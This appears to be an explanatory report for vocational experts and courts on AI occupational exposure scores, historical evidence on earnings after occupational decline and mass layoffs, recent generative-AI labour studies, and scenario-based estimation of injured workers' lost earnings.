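**Anthropic**, the company that makes the Claude models, measures what people use Claude for. Its economists Massenkoff and McCrory matched conversations and automated requests to O\*NET tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the formula. A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the work-related data and Eloundou and colleagues rated it at least 0.5. Otherwise its score is

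Task score = ½ + ½ × (share of uses in which Claude does the work with little human input)

If Claude does the work in 40% of uses and helps a person do it in the rest, the task scores 0.7. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. The highest occupation score is 0.73, but the mean is 0.08 because most tasks do not pass both tests. A task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as unexposed in 2023 scores zero, even if people now often use Claude for it.

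Microsoft's AI exposure measure comes from 200,000 conversations with Copilot in 2024. Tomlinson and colleagues matched them to work activities, then combined how much of an occupation's work appears in the conversations, how often Copilot completes it successfully, and how much of the activity it can cover. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reproduces scores of 0.49 for interpreters and translators and 0.01 for roofers.

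Scores based on use also depend on who the users are. A low score can mean that AI is bad at the work, or that people in the occupation use a different product or have not started using AI. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) held the design of an employment study fixed and changed only the platform supplying the exposure scores. The estimated effect after ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9, and scores from one vendor's consumer and business channels gave effects in opposite directions.

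### The four BLS categories

In August 2026, BLS combined these five scores into a single classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which covers 831 occupations. For each score, the bureau ranked occupations by the percentage of others that scored lower. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three ranks based on what AI could do (Felten, Eloundou and Eisfeldt) and the median of the two based on observed use (Anthropic and Microsoft). A clustering algorithm sorted the occupations into four groups based on these two medians: low, moderate, high and very high.

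In a hypothetical example, an occupation ranks at 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 on the three capability scores and at 0.75 and 0.95 on the two usage scores, so both medians are 0.85. The algorithm compares this pair of medians with the pairs for all other occupations. For 211 of the 4,155 ranks, the source didn't cover the occupation, so BLS estimated the rank from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

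Taking medians reduces the influence of any one odd score, but the five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues borrowed the framework of Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic uses the Eloundou ratings to filter tasks. If that framework is wrong about a kind of work, three of the five sources may share the error.

BLS warns that its AI exposure categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, estimate how many workers AI will replace, or give the probability that employers will adopt it. An occupation rated "very high" will not necessarily lose jobs, and one rated "low" may still lose them. The categories do not distinguish AI that does a task from AI that helps a worker do it. They also treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks, ignoring cases in which one task that AI can't do delays all the others.

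### How far the scores disagree

Research teams measure different things, so their scores rank very different jobs as most exposed to AI. Steele and Cruz compared seven scores. The top occupation was telephone operator in the score by Eloundou and colleagues, genetic counsellor in the one by Felten and colleagues, and wastewater treatment operator in Webb's, which is based on the wording of AI patents. The newer scores agree with each other somewhat better than the older ones do, but Steele and Cruz found that the seven did not rank jobs similarly.

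Some of the disagreement between exposure scores comes from how much weight they give to tasks that need extra software. Mouchel and colleagues built a new index from the ratings of seven AI models and compared it with the Eloundou scores. With the usual half weight for these tasks, the version they adjusted to match observed Claude use counted fewer exposed workers than the Eloundou scores did. When only direct exposure was included, it counted more. Mouchel and colleagues say the weight cannot be determined from data, because it reflects how much credit to give today to software that nobody has built yet.

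The choice of AI model as rater can matter even more. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three recent models the same tasks and instructions. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between two models was as low as 57% of ratings. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* puts the range at 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much less so. Yin noticed the problem while working with vocational rehabilitation programmes in Maine and Virginia, which help people with disabilities find work. Courts similarly ask rehabilitation counsellors what work injured plaintiffs could find.

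British evidence suggests that the order of occupations is more reliable than the size of the scores. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate the same tasks, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said the tasks were in their own jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models agreed much more closely on rankings, with correlations between pairs of models of 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The American researchers found less agreement about rankings, perhaps partly because the British study weighted every model's ratings using the same workers' reports.

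More detailed instructions may help models agree. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated nearly 18,000 tasks. Each model gave a score of zero to about 43% of the tasks (42.8% to 43.9%), mostly because the work was physical, but the models still differed on how exposed the remaining tasks were. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), the tasks on which models disagreed most were heavily concentrated in administrative and clerical work. The warehouse worker's desk job may well be administrative or clerical.

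A single score for an occupation also hides differences between the people in it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which scored job advertisements one by one, found that exposure varied with seniority within the same occupation and changed over time. An injured worker who changes career at 35 will probably start in a junior post, whose tasks can differ from the occupation's average.

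### Frey and Osborne's forecast and its record

Most exposure scores are too new to test over ten years, but one set from 2013 is old enough. That year the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to score the rest from nine O\*NET ratings of skills they thought machines would struggle with, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%, and many readers took this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

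Broady and colleagues, who work with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the probabilities with what happened to 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's probability | Occupations | Occupations that shrank | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.70) | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
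| Low (below 0.30) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk group did best on employment, so the scores contained some information, but they predicted the outcomes of individual occupations poorly. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, who had a probability of 0.99, but rose by 131% among fashion and other models, who had a probability of 0.98. Pay followed no clear pattern, and even telemarketers' average pay rose by 22%. The pay figures are not adjusted for inflation, and consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over the same years.

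The test is limited because its 70 occupations came from Microsoft's lists of the occupations most and least suited to Copilot, so they do not represent all 702. The period includes the pandemic, and each average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one. Excluding one occupation, models, employment in the high-risk group fell by more than 6% on average. Frey and Osborne also estimated what computers could do without giving a date by which employers would use them.

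The warehouse worker's two kinds of work show how the choice of score could affect a claim. Forklift drivers are classified as industrial truck and tractor operators, and many desk jobs open to a newcomer are in customer service.

| | Industrial truck and tractor operators | Customer service representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Microsoft's Copilot score | 0.01 | 0.44 |
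| Change in employment, 2019–24 | +28% | −7% |
| Change in pay, 2019–24 | +26% | +22% |

An expert who used Frey and Osborne's probabilities in 2017 could have argued that the injury had moved him to a safer occupation, making his loss smaller, while an expert who uses the Copilot score today could argue the opposite. Employment has so far moved in line with the Copilot score, but that score is based on a chatbot and leaves out robots, which Frey and Osborne also considered. By 2053, robots may matter more to warehouse work than chatbots.

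In Steele and Cruz's comparison, Frey and Osborne's probabilities are highest for low-paid occupations, while scores published since 2020 tend to rise with pay. Frey and Osborne gave writers a probability of 0.04 because they believed creative work was hard to automate. Language models could write ten years later, and the warehouse worker's projection covers almost three times that period.

### Why a score cannot be turned into a pay cut

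Exposure scores are often percentages, but they don't measure how much pay will fall. It would be a mistake, for example, for an expert to reduce the warehouse worker's residual earnings by 51% because the $40,000 desk job is 51% exposed.

In Yin and colleagues' comparison, one AI model put the average job's exposure at 14% and another put it at 51%. If the desk job had average exposure and its pay were cut by that percentage, with warehouse pay unchanged, his loss would rise from $235,600 to about $367,500 using the first rating or about $716,200 using the second. The choice of AI model would change the loss by almost $349,000, considerably more than the original claim.

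The calculation would be wrong even with a perfectly reliable score, because the percentage counts tasks rather than the labour AI saves. Suppose half of a clerk's tasks are directly exposed, all tasks take equal time, and AI halves the time for each exposed task. The clerk's exposure is 50%, but the time saved is 25%. Another clerk could score 50% because every task would need software that does not yet exist, and AI would save that clerk no time today.

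How much labour an employer cuts after saving time depends on whether the technology can replace the worker or needs one. Steele and Cruz illustrate this with a firm that makes reports using software, *A*, and analysts' time, *H*:

Output = [½*A*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily analysts and software can replace each other. It is close to 1 when replacement is easy and negative when the firm needs both. The firm starts with 10 units of each and produces 10 reports. AI then doubles what the software can do. With the same analysts, output rises to 13.3 reports if ρ is −1 and to 14.8 if ρ is 0.8.

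The difference is much greater if customers still want only ten reports. The firm then needs a third fewer analyst hours when ρ is −1 and more than 80% fewer when ρ is 0.8. The software improves by the same amount in both cases, and the analysts' tasks could have the same exposure score. If lower prices led customers to order more reports, the firm might keep all its analysts or hire more. BLS projected strong growth for software developers partly for this reason.

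Fewer hours do not necessarily mean lower pay either, as the telemarketers' record suggests. Pay may rise when AI takes over the simplest parts of a job, because the remaining work may require more skill. It may fall when AI takes over the most skilled parts, because more people can then do the job. An exposure score counts both kinds of task the same way.

The BLS categories are even less suitable for the calculation because they come from ranks. An occupation at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of the others, whether AI can help with most of its tasks or only a few. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, all the ranks would stay the same. An occupation can also move up a category without any change in its own exposure, because others have moved down.

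Each score also reflects the AI of its time. BLS says its three capability sources assume AI no better than what was available by mid-2023. The 2023 ratings describe a language model that answers questions, possibly with extra software around it. Mouchel and colleagues had to rewrite the definitions for 2026 to describe a system that browses the web, uses office software and carries out multi-step plans. A score from 2023 may therefore understate what AI can do now, and a score from 2026 will probably understate what it can do in the 2040s.

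These errors can bias an estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Treating exposed tasks as lost pay overstates the effect of present AI, while scoring exposure by older AI capabilities leaves out the effect of future AI.

### What a vocational expert can use a score for

An exposure score can help an expert decide which jobs to investigate. If BLS places a proposed desk job in the "very high" category, the expert has reason to go beyond the usual wage survey and, for example, ask local employers whether they still hire beginners and how they use AI. Even if the job is in the "low" category, the expert should check for other threats, such as robots, which the sources behind the categories largely leave out.

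The task ratings behind an exposure score are often more useful than the total, because jobs with the same title can involve different tasks. Some claims adjusters estimate damage from photographs, while others interview claimants and negotiate settlements. To get evidence about the job at issue rather than the average job with that title, an expert can go through the O\*NET task list with the injured person or an employer, mark which tasks the person would do, and find out which of them AI already handles in that workplace.

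Scores can also help compare the jobs open to a person before and after the injury, if the expert uses the same score from the same year for both. A large gap in rank that appears in several independently built scores is some evidence that AI will affect the two jobs differently. For the warehouse worker, the expert should report that Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Microsoft's score point in opposite directions, and explain which technology each one covers. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin recommends giving the range of plausible estimates instead of a single number. Henseke and colleagues' results suggest that averaging several raters can narrow that range. Averaging nine raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96, although it cannot remove an error that all nine share.

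An expert who uses an AI exposure score should state who made it, when, which AI system it assumes, and how it treats tasks that need additional software. The opposing expert can then recalculate the score under other assumptions. If a desk job drops from "highly exposed" to average when the score counts only tasks the AI can help with on its own, the court should know that the "highly exposed" label depended on software that did not yet exist.

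## What happens to pay when an occupation declines

An exposure score can help an expert identify an occupation at risk, but a court needs to know how much money a person would lose if that occupation declined. The best evidence comes from people whose occupations shrank in the past. Most of them moved to other work, and in percentage terms their lifetime earnings fell by much less than the number of jobs in those occupations. Those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs did considerably worse.

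### Swedish careers from 1986 to 2013

The study that comes closest to a court's question is Swedish. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used records covering the whole population to follow people aged 25 to 36 in 1985. It added up each person's earnings from 1986 to 2013, which at 28 years is about as long as the warehouse worker's projected working life.

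The economists counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. Typists, telephone operators and welders were among the declining occupations. Because the data were American, the Swedish workers' own careers did not affect which occupations counted. About 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined.

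People in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the 28 years than people of the same sex, age, education, pay and county in other occupations. They also spent about six months less in work. Among people in similar occupations and industries, the earnings gap was only about 2%. That comparison is fairer, but the occupations in it also differ less in how much they shrank.

People who were in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8% to 11% of their earnings and worked 1.2 to 1.4 years less. A simple theory predicts instead that the best workers lose the most, because few outstanding typists, for example, would be equally outstanding cashiers. The economists attribute their result to the difficulty of changing occupations. People who will be good at a new job probably find one sooner, while others spend longer out of work. About a third of the working time that people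 in declining occupations lost was due to unemployment.

An analyst can use the Swedish results to convert an employment projection into a rough change in earnings. For every ten percentage points by which an occupation's employment growth fell behind, its workers lost 0.8% to 1.3% of their career earnings, and Edin and colleagues consider these upper bounds. BLS projects that employment in office and administrative support will grow 7.5 percentage points less than total employment over ten years. If that gap kept widening at the same rate for 27 years, it would reach about 20 points, and workers would lose 1.6% to 2.6% of their career earnings. For the warehouse worker's desk job, that is about $15,000 to $25,000 of his $942,400 in residual earnings. Even this estimate may be too high, because the Swedish losses were concentrated in occupations that shrank a lot, and smaller declines made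 little difference.

### Mass layoffs

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers stop replacing people who retire or leave, but workers lose more pay when they are laid off. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to study people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and left while it was cutting its workforce sharply. Several years later, they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Even those who found jobs at similar firms had large losses.

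Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow American men for 20 years after they lost jobs in mass layoffs. The men had worked for their employers for at least three years. In present value, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

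The table applies these results to the warehouse worker's $40,000 desk job. Each row assumes that the decline or layoff happens, that his loss is the average for that group, and that warehouse pay does not change. The layoffs occur after ten years.

| What happens to the desk job | Loss found in the study | Fall in his residual earnings | Increase in his $235,600 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation declines, compared with similar occupations (Edin and colleagues) | 2% of career earnings | $18,800 | 8% |
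| Occupation declines, compared with similar people | 5% of career earnings | $47,100 | 20% |
| Occupation declines and he is among its lowest paid | 8% to 11% of career earnings | $75,400 to $103,700 | 32% to 44% |
| Layoff when unemployment is low (Davis and von Wachter) | 1.4 years of pay | $50,700 | 22% |
| Layoff when unemployment is high | 2.8 years of pay | $101,400 | 43% |
| Layoff, with the loss lasting until retirement (Jacobson and colleagues) | 25% of pay each year | $140,900 | 60% |

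The last row gives the same figure as the earlier example in which AI cut desk pay by 25% from the eleventh year. So that example assumes the equivalent of a mass layoff from a long-held job, with no recovery before retirement. The two rows from Davis and von Wachter would be somewhat higher at the report's net discount rate of 1%, because the economists discounted later years at 5%.

The loss also depends on how long the person has held the job. Workers laid off after many years lose pay that reflected their seniority and their knowledge of one firm. The warehouse worker would have ten years in the desk job by then, but someone laid off after a year would have less of that pay to lose.

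### Telephone operators

Both Swedish and American workers usually had other jobs to move to. The history of American telephone operators shows how much a worker's age at the time of a change can matter. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of its telephone network, replacing operators who had connected calls by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities where AT&T made the change at different times.

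Automatic telephone switches eliminated most operators' jobs, which had been among the most common for young American women. Young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely as before to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. Using linked census records, Feigenbaum and Gross found that women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. The census did not record wages until 1940, so a court cannot take a percentage loss from this evidence.

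It does support treating an injured child differently from an injured adult. A child who had not yet chosen an occupation resembles the women who came after the switches, while an adult with years of experience in a declining occupation is more like the existing operators.

### Why pay can rise while jobs disappear

These studies measure what happened to people after their occupations shrank, but they do not explain why pay within a shrinking occupation sometimes rises, as it did for telemarketers. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* offers an explanation based on which parts of a job a machine takes over.

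One model treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which require more expertise than others. It assumes that someone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round, and that every worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain after automation. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the average difficulty of the remaining work rises. Fewer people qualify for the job, and those who do can command higher pay. If the machine takes over the difficult tasks, more people qualify, so employment can grow while pay falls.

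Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, but the effects were opposite.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Mostly simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly harder tasks, such as working out prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, weighing and stocking goods |
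| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 538,000 to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Average hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations, comparing their tasks in 1977 with those in 2018. They measured the expertise in each task by how specialised the words in its official description were. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, they report that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment fell.

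Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank without a clear fall in pay. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Both explanations predict fewer jobs, but an expert witness would have difficulty telling them apart for a single occupation.

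Average pay in an occupation can also be a poor guide to how its original workers fared, because it leaves out those who left. Suppose 90 clerks earn $50,000 each. Software takes over their easiest tasks, and 60 of them stay and earn $60,000. The other 30 move to jobs that pay $35,000. Pay in the occupation has risen by 20%, but the original 90 clerks now earn an average of $51,667, only 3% more. Each has either gained $10,000 a year or lost $15,000. An expert who projects a clerk's uninjured earnings from the occupation's higher pay assumes that the clerk would have stayed.

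AI could raise or lower the claim of the desk worker whose injury stops her from concentrating for long. If AI takes over the simple parts of her old job, she might have earned more without the injury, provided she could have done the harder work that remained. Her claim would then be larger than $235,600. If AI takes over the harder parts, her uninjured pay might fall, which would reduce her claim.

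The effect on pay can also change direction over time. Autor and Thompson describe how software and handheld scanners removed much of the skilled work from warehouses, while employment there grew. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, and the remaining jobs may become more technical and better paid. The warehouse worker's uninjured earnings could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether he would have kept one of those jobs.

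### Generative AI and the number of jobs

Evidence on generative AI covers less than four years, but the samples are large. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and measured changes in employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

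Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and in the most exposed group by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

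Employers mostly reduced hiring, and young workers in occupations exposed to AI were no more likely than before to leave their jobs. Employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the most exposed group's shortfall against the least exposed from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The payroll sample also has a larger share of large firms than the economy does. From 2022 to 2024 it showed a gap of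 about 13 points, while a large government survey showed about 2, too small to distinguish from zero.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used another government survey, the Current Population Survey, to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. They estimated how much each occupation's exposure to AI had increased between the time before generative AI and the arrival of systems that carry out tasks independently. A one standard deviation larger increase, about the difference between a typical office occupation and a typical computer occupation, was associated with about 8% fewer workers under 30, and about 10% fewer among those without a degree. Total employment did not change detectably, and the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by about 4.5%.

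Clerical work contributed most to the fall among young workers, and customer service representatives alone accounted for about a quarter of it. Computer occupations, which had the largest increase in exposure, accounted for only 2%. These results are more relevant to the warehouse worker than reports about young programmers are, because he has no degree and might well look for work in customer service.

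Government job counts are consistent with this. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026), 18 occupations that BLS had identified as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs in total, lost 0.2% of their jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. The group includes medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers grew quickly, so the other 17 occupations together must have lost more than 0.2%. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses. These counts are not adjusted for other causes.

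### Generative AI and pay

Pay has changed less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with one employer, salaries grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime and commissions, which can be a large part of pay in well-paid occupations.

In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), Chen, Kane and colleagues built a comparison for each occupation with above-average exposure, using less exposed occupations weighted so that their combined earnings had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. Between ChatGPT's release and August 2025, weekly earnings in the exposed occupations were on average about $89 higher, in 2010 prices, than expected from the comparison. Unemployment barely changed.

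Average pay in an occupation can rise without any individual receiving a rise. If employers hire fewer beginners, the average goes up because the remaining workers are older and more experienced. In Dominski and colleagues' data, average hourly pay rose by about 1.9% for each standard deviation of increased exposure, but the change was almost zero after they accounted for workers' characteristics. The survey that Chen and colleagues used also changed in April 2024 how it recorded very high earnings, which could have raised the averages in well-paid occupations.

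The same problem can affect an ordinary local wage survey. If office employers stop hiring beginners, the average pay for office jobs will rise, and a vocational expert who uses that average to estimate an injured newcomer's residual earnings will set them too high.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including office clerks, accountants and software developers. The study compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, chatbot use had no average effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users.

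### Why the studies give different answers

The Danish results conflict less with the American finding about young workers than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment fell among young people in exposed occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This suggests that something other than AI may be responsible. However, comparing these workplaces with others would miss any effect of AI on both, such as employers hiring less because they expect AI to improve.

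American studies that compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones can detect effects across a whole occupation, but they also pick up anything else that has affected office work differently from other work. Remote work, for example, can make beginners harder to train. When Dominski and colleagues controlled for how common remote work was in each occupation, their estimated effect for workers under 30 shrank by a third to a half.

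Timing also explains some of the difference. The Danish data end in December 2024. In the American survey, three-year comparisons ending in 2025 showed a fall of 3% to 5% among workers under 30, while those ending in 2026 showed a fall of about 8%. According to Dominski and colleagues, whose data end in June 2026, AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, came into wide use at work only in January of that year.

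Results can also change as researchers revise their methods. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Dominski and Lee found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in occupations where exposure had increased. The 2026 paper, which uses newer data and a new exposure score, finds no significant change in total employment or unemployment. An expert should therefore check a study's date and version before relying on its figures, and check again if a case takes years to reach trial.

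### From the average worker to a claimant

In recent American evidence, experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have not, on average, lost employment or pay so far. The desk worker was one of these workers before her injury, so the evidence gives little support for reducing her uninjured earnings. The warehouse worker has to enter office work as a beginner, and the decline has been greatest at entry level. This supports a lower estimate of his residual earnings, or at least assuming a longer search for his first desk job.

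The studies do not show how much lower, because they use age to identify beginners. A 35-year-old newcomer has work experience that a 23-year-old lacks, but he may also compete with people who have done office work for ten years. Among workers aged 30 to 49 without a degree, Dominski and colleagues estimated a fall of about 3%, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Unemployment rates would not settle the question either, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. An injured warehouse worker whom no office will hire counts as an unemployed warehouse worker.

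It also matters whether people chose to change occupation. Danish chatbot users who did so saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But they moved because a better opportunity was available, and they could have stayed, so their gains are weak support for a defendant's argument that an injured person could also do well by changing occupation. The warehouse worker cannot go back to lifting, so his position is closer to that of someone who has lost a job. He also lacks the experience that would help him get a good job.

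Older studies may understate losses from AI because people in declining occupations could usually find similar work that was not declining. When Edin and colleagues left out groups of related occupations in which only some had declined, the estimated earnings loss rose from 2–5% to 3–6%, possibly because the excluded workers had more similar jobs to move to. The clerical jobs that employed many young women after telephone switching was automated are now among those most exposed to AI.

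Earlier computers could do only work that people could describe in explicit rules. Modern AI learns from examples, so it may also take over tasks that displaced workers used to move into. Autor and Thompson expect new kinds of expertise to emerge, but note that these typically benefit different people from those whose skills have lost value. Their example is factory workers displaced by automation, who rarely became programmers.

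The Swedish percentages also measure losses relative to people whose occupations did not decline. Swedish median wages grew by about 1.8% a year after inflation during the study period, so someone could earn 5% less than a comparable worker and still be better off than before. If AI reduced pay across most occupations, the comparison group would lose too, and the percentages would leave out that shared loss. Studies of a single declining occupation therefore cannot supply a figure for near-total automation.

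An expert can list the jobs a claimant would probably move to if the first job disappeared, and check whether the same technology threatens those jobs too. If the warehouse worker could move from customer service to dispatching deliveries or working at a hospital reception desk, the expert should look at hiring in each of those jobs separately. If all of his realistic alternatives are clerical, the 2% loss from the Swedish study is probably too low for him. The 8% to 11% loss among the lowest-paid third is a closer comparison because he would start near the bottom of the pay range, but it also comes from a period when many clerical jobs were open to people who had to change jobs.

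## Building and weighting scenarios

When past occupational declines are not a useful guide, as with AI taking over most kinds of work, an expert can describe several possible futures, calculate the worker's loss in each, and report the results side by side. If the court needs a single number, the expert can average the losses, weighting each by how likely that future is.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

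Worklife tables already average over one kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows whether a particular 35-year-old man will be in the labour force for another 14 years or 33, but large surveys show how common each outcome is. This is ordinary risk, because the probabilities are known fairly well.

AI's effect on pay over the next three decades is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities of outcomes. Economists have built models in which wages rise forever and models in which they collapse, and a few years of data cannot show which is right. Forecasts vary widely too. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and to forecast the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050. The middle 80% of their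 pooled forecasts ran from about 45% to 65%. The actual share was 62.6% in January 2025.

Ordinary risks largely cancel out over many claims, since one man who stops work at 50 offsets another who works until 70. But if AI halves office pay, it does so for every claimant who depends on a desk job, so if one of their awards was too low, the others probably were too.

### How to build a scenario

A scenario is one internally consistent path for technology, jobs and pay. The expert begins with the things that would drive the outcome, usually these four:

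- **Capability:** what AI systems and robots can do, and when.
- **Adoption:** how quickly employers use them.
- **Demand:** whether cheaper output leads customers to buy much more of it.
- **Policy:** whether governments slow automation, reserve some work for people, or support those who lose jobs.

Karger and colleagues offer three ready-made scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or technical problems could delay its use. Economists in the survey often cited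 slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

The expert then sets separate paths for pay and employment, both in the job the worker lost and in the one he can still do. The paths are separate because employment can fall without lowering average pay. In Edhan and Hellman's model (*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, 2026), total labour income can shrink near full automation because fewer jobs need people, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

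Suppose desk jobs still pay $40,000 from year 11, but the warehouse worker has only a 75% chance of keeping one and otherwise never works again. His average loss is $376,500, the same as if desk pay had fallen by 25%, but he would lose $235,600 if he kept a desk job and $799,200 if he did not. A scenario with only one path for pay would not show this difference, which would matter a great deal to him.

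Interest rates have to fit the scenario as well. If AI made the economy grow much faster, interest rates would probably rise, and a lump sum paid today would grow faster. If the net discount rate rose from 1% to 5% in year 11, a 25% fall in desk pay would leave him with a loss of about $299,000 instead of $376,500.

### When machines outrun investment

Economic models can help an expert choose paths that are consistent with one another. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. Their model divides work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines become able to do tasks that need more computing, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so having more of one is of little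 use without more of the others.

In this model, pay depends on whether workers are scarce. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so labour is about 18% of the total. If machines can do less than 82% of tasks, there are too few workers for the tasks that only people can do, and workers earn more than the return on a unit of capital. Beyond 82%, if capital stays the same, there are more workers than those tasks need. The surplus workers compete with machines, and everyone's pay falls to the return on a unit of capital. With the paper's parameters, that is about 64% below the starting wage, even though nearly a fifth of tasks still need people.

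Investment can prevent the collapse, because more machines produce more of the easy tasks and so make the human ones more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With their parameters, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. They simulate four paths:

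| Path | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, and some tasks always remain | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
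| Bout of automation | Many tasks go quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

These paths illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. For instance, the same parameters give capital a 40% annual return, net of depreciation, after a collapse. The results also depend on what else is scarce. When the economists add a fixed resource such as minerals to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

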